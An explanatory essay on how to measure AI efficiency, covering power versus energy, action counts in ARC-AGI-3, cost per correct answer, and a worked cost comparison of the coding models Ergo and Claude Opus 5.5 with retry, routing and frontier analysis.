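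The number of operations predicts running time poorly because a chip can do some operations in parallel, while others have to wait for earlier results or for data from memory. *The Framework Tax* (2023) makes the same point about language models. Parameter counts are a poor guide to the amount of arithmetic, because a model can apply one set of parameters repeatedly, which saves memory but no arithmetic, or hold a huge number of parameters and use only a few for each token.

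The denominator can also include the cost of building the system. Suppose one model costs $1 million to train and $1 per answer, and another costs $10 million to train and $0.50 per answer. The second becomes cheaper overall after 18 million answers. If the denominator leaves out training, the second model looks cheaper however few people use it. Dehghani and colleagues note that training costs matter more when developers have to retrain a model often, as with systems that recommend products.

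### Watts and joules

Dividing results by power can rank AI systems differently than dividing them by energy. Power, in watts, is the rate at which a chip uses energy, and energy, in joules, is power multiplied by time. Suppose two chips run the same model, which answers 70 percent of questions correctly. The chip that draws less power scores higher per watt, but if it takes long enough to finish, it uses more energy and scores lower per joule.

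| Chip | Power | Time per answer | Energy per answer | Accuracy per watt | Accuracy per kilojoule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 W | 10 s | 1,000 J | 0.007 | 0.70 |
| Slow | 50 W | 40 s | 2,000 J | 0.014 | 0.35 |

The slow chip does better per watt but worse per joule. Watts are the right denominator when heat is the limit, as in a thin laptop that can't cool itself, and joules are the right one when the owner is worried about the battery or the electricity bill.

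In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) used a million chat and reasoning questions to measure accuracy per watt and accuracy per joule for small models that run on a personal computer instead of in a data centre. They define accuracy per watt as average accuracy divided by average power, and accuracy per joule as average accuracy divided by average energy per question.

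Between 2023 and 2025, the best combination of small model and local chip improved 5.3-fold in accuracy per watt and 18-fold in accuracy per joule. Accuracy itself rose 3.1-fold, from 23.2 to 71.3 percent, which contributed equally to both gains. The rest came from hardware. Newer chips drew less power, which raised both ratios, and finished sooner, which raised only accuracy per joule. Models therefore contributed more than chips to the gain per watt, but less to the gain per joule.

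Data-centre chips were more efficient than local ones running the same models. NVIDIA's B200 achieved 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of Apple's M4 Max and 1.6 to 2.3 times the accuracy per joule. Both chips handled one question at a time, but a data centre normally handles many at once. Batches of 64 raised a data-centre chip's accuracy per joule 11- to 20-fold, so the usual gap is probably much larger. However, Saad-Falcon and colleagues metered only the processor, and including the cooling that power usage effectiveness (PUE) is meant to capture would reduce the data centre's advantage.

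### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the organization ARC Prize, uses the number of actions an AI takes to complete each level as its denominator, rather than any measure of computing. It places the AI in unfamiliar games whose rules it has to discover. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the original rules divided a human's number of actions by the AI's and squared the result. If the human needed 20 actions, an AI that took 40 got (20/40)² = 25 percent for the level, and one that took 200 got 1 percent.

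ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines an action as a move that affects the game, so reasoning steps and tool calls don't count. An AI can therefore improve its score by thinking longer before each move. Retrodict, an entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, makes its model explain everything recorded so far before it takes another action. The test's designers wanted AIs to substitute uncounted thinking for counted moves, because they were trying to measure how quickly an AI learns from experience. The same denominator would suit a robot in a factory, where a wrong move can break something and an extra minute of computing costs a few cents.

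When the test launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent. By the end of July, a system called Tycho had scored 100 percent on the public demonstration games, at a cost of $2,986. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that leading models now tend either to miss a game's rules or to understand them and then play about as efficiently as people do.

The human baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that luck could determine this number. If a lucky player lowered the baseline for the level above from 20 actions to 16, the score of an AI that took 40 would drop from 25 to 16 percent, even if it played exactly the same way. ARC Prize made the baseline less sensitive to unusual performances. It also plots scores against dollars per task on its *ARC-AGI-3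 Leaderboard*, so readers can see how much money was spent to save actions.

### Cost per correct answer

Money lets a buyer add up different resources. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the cost of a correct answer as

*v* = *C*/*R*,

where *C* is the expected cost of one attempt at a problem and *R* is the probability that the attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model needs 1/*R* of them on average to get a correct answer. At $0.10 per attempt and a success rate of 25 percent, a correct answer costs $0.40. If the model never succeeds, *v* is infinite, so Erol and colleagues add a human expert, who can always solve the problem at a known wage.

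The tests covered models from 2024 and early 2025. For adding two-digit numbers, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, cost about $0.00005 per correct answer, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost about 400 times as much. On AIME 2024, a high-school math competition, o1 was cheaper. With an expert available for the problems where a person was cheaper, the cost averaged $2.85 per problem with o1 and $15.33 with the small model. The lowest cost of a correct answer on MATH-500 halved roughly every 2.6 months between May 2024 and February 2025.

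Taking a vote among three answers brought no saving on any of the six tests. A three-way vote triples the cost, so it lowers the cost per success, *C*/*R*, only if it more than triples the success rate, which is impossible for a model that already succeeds more than a third of the time. Voting can still be worthwhile, because *C*/*R* includes the cost of a failed attempt but not the harm done by a wrong answer. Suppose voting raises a model's success rate from 70 to 80 percent and its cost per question from 1 to 3. The cost per success rises from 1.4 to 3.75, yet a hospital might gladly pay 2 more per question to avoid one wrong answer in every ten questions.

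### Choosing between Ergo and Opus

Amazon (2026) released Ergo, a coding model with downloadable weights, on 1 December 2026. Ergo passed 65 percent of tasks on Amazon's in-house coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports Amazon's claim that Ergo did the work at a tenth of the cost and about 3.5 times as fast.

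If an Ergo attempt costs 1 unit, an Opus attempt costs 10. Ergo succeeds 65% of the time and Opus 85%, so the cost per success is 1/0.65 = 1.5 for Ergo and 10/0.85 = 11.8 for Opus, and Ergo looks almost eight times as good. If the buyer gives each task to one model once, and every failure causes a loss of *L*, the expected total per task is 1 + 0.35*L* for Ergo and 10 + 0.15*L* for Opus.

| Loss per failure | Ergo | Opus 5.5 | Cheaper |
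|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | Ergo |
| 20 | 8 | 13 | Ergo |
| 45 | 16.75 | 16.75 | tie |
| 100 | 36 | 25 | Opus |

Opus costs 9 units more per task than Ergo, where one unit is Ergo's average cost per task, $1.41. Its success rate is 20 percentage points higher, so each additional success costs 45 units, or about $63. The buyer has to judge whether an additional success is worth that much, just as an agency choosing between two sizes of one project should look at the extra benefit per extra dollar. If an engineer takes two hours to fix a failure at $60 an hour, the cost of a failure, *L*, is $120. That is more than $63, so Opus is the better choice.

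The threshold depends on the workload. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien had both models turn a podcast transcript into a summary with links, and Opus cost three to five times as much as Ergo, rather than ten times. With those ratios and Amazon's pass rates, the threshold would fall to between 10 and 20 units. Ergo produced 23 percent more output tokens than Opus, so a buyer who counted tokens would have called it less efficient, but its tokens are much cheaper, at $3 per million compared with $20.

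Pass rates vary even more between tests. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Ergo scored 74.2 percent in Amazon's runs and Opus scored 71.3 percent. If Ergo also costs less on that benchmark, Opus is not the better choice at any value of *L*. On Amazon's test of very long tasks, Ergo passed 20.5 percent and Opus passed 60.1 percent. If Opus still cost ten times as much per attempt, the threshold would be about 23.

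### When the buyer can detect failures

A failed attempt does much less harm if the buyer notices it and tries again. Suppose an automatic test catches every failure for free, and each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. A correct result then costs 1.5 on average from Ergo and 11.8 from Opus. No failure goes undetected, so *L* no longer affects the comparison and Ergo is better for every buyer. These are the conditions under which comparing systems by cost per success is correct.

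Checking usually costs something. If human review costs *k* per attempt, the average costs per accepted result are (1 + *k*)/0.65 and (10 + *k*)/0.85. Opus becomes cheaper once *k* exceeds about 28 ($40), because the reviewer has fewer bad attempts to read. The Rundown AI advises teams to compare the cost of an accepted result, including retries and human review.

Tests also miss some failures. Suppose the automatic test is free but lets a tenth of them through. About 5.1 percent of the results accepted from Ergo would then be wrong, compared with 1.7 percent of those from Opus. The loss from failures matters again, but because fewer get through, Opus is the better choice only when *L* is above about 300.

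### When some tasks never succeed

A model with a 65 percent pass rate might have a 65 percent chance of solving each task, or it might always solve 65 percent of the tasks and never solve the rest. If the buyer can detect failures for free and allows up to three attempts per task, the extra attempts raise the pass rate only in the first case.

| What lies behind Ergo's 65 percent | Solved within three attempts | Average cost |
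|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 65 percent chance | 96% | 1.47 |
| Some tasks always succeed, others never | 65% | 1.70 |

In the first case, retrying Ergo succeeds more often and costs less than a single attempt by Opus. In the second, every retry fails, so an agent told to keep going until it succeeded would never stop. Real workloads probably fall somewhere in between. Running each task several times and recording its success rate, as Erol and colleagues do, shows where a workload falls.

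For tasks that Ergo can't solve, the buyer can switch models instead of retrying. Suppose Opus solves everything that Ergo solves and another 20 percent of tasks. Trying Ergo first and sending its failures to Opus costs 1 + 0.35 × 10 = 4.5 per task. This solves the same 85 percent of tasks as using Opus for everything, at less than half the cost. The combination beats using Ergo alone once *L* exceeds 17.5.

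Another option is to predict which model a task needs before trying it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80.2 million questions, with a program that sent each one to either a small local model or a large one in a data centre. The program chose correctly only 80 percent of the time, but it still cut energy use by 64 percent and cost by 59 percent compared with sending everything to the large model. The local chips were less efficient than the data-centre ones, so the saving came from giving easy questions to smaller models. A table of chips ranked by accuracy per joule would not show this saving.

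Erol and colleagues' figures that include a human expert also depend on predicting which problems the model will fail, because they use the cheaper of model and expert for each problem. A buyer who has to find this out by paying for failed attempts will spend more.

### Reporting a frontier before a ranking

A fair comparison starts with a table that lists the output and each resource in separate columns. Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting every available measure of resource use, plotting quality against each one, and limiting efficiency claims to the hardware and software tested. The table for Amazon's coding test might begin as follows, with the cost and time for Opus derived from Amazon's ratios.

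| System | Tasks passed | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | 65.4% | $1.41 | 14.3 min |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58.6% | $1.58 | 21.7 min |
| Opus 5.5 | 85.3% | about $14 | about 50 min |

The next step is to remove every *dominated* system, meaning one that another system matches or beats in every column and beats in at least one. Ergo passes more tasks than the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, for less money and in less time, so nobody who cares only about these three columns should choose Kimi. The remaining systems, Ergo and Opus, form the *frontier*. This comparison gives the partial ordering that Yudkowsky was prepared to settle for, and it requires no weights. The result still depends on the columns and the tasks. Kimi beats Ergo on DeepSWE, by 77.9 percent to 74.2, so a buyer whose work resembles that benchmark should put Kimi back in the comparison.

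The report should keep every undominated system, even if it looks like a poor compromise. Suppose a fourth system passes 70 percent of tasks and costs 7 units. It is better than Ergo only when *L* is above 120, but Opus is better than it whenever *L* is above 20, so no loss per failure makes it the best choice. A buyer who can't spend more than 8 units on any single task would still want it, because Opus costs more than that.

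Anyone comparing the systems should apply prices only after that, and should say whose prices they are. If only the bill and the loss from failures matter, a buyer should prefer Opus when a failure costs more than $63. If an engineer also sits idle while the model works, at $1 a minute, the threshold rises to about $242 because Opus takes about 36 minutes longer per task. Ergo is then the better model for the engineer whose failures cost $120. If the same engineer can start the task at the end of the day and read the result the next morning, the waiting costs nothing and Opus is better again.
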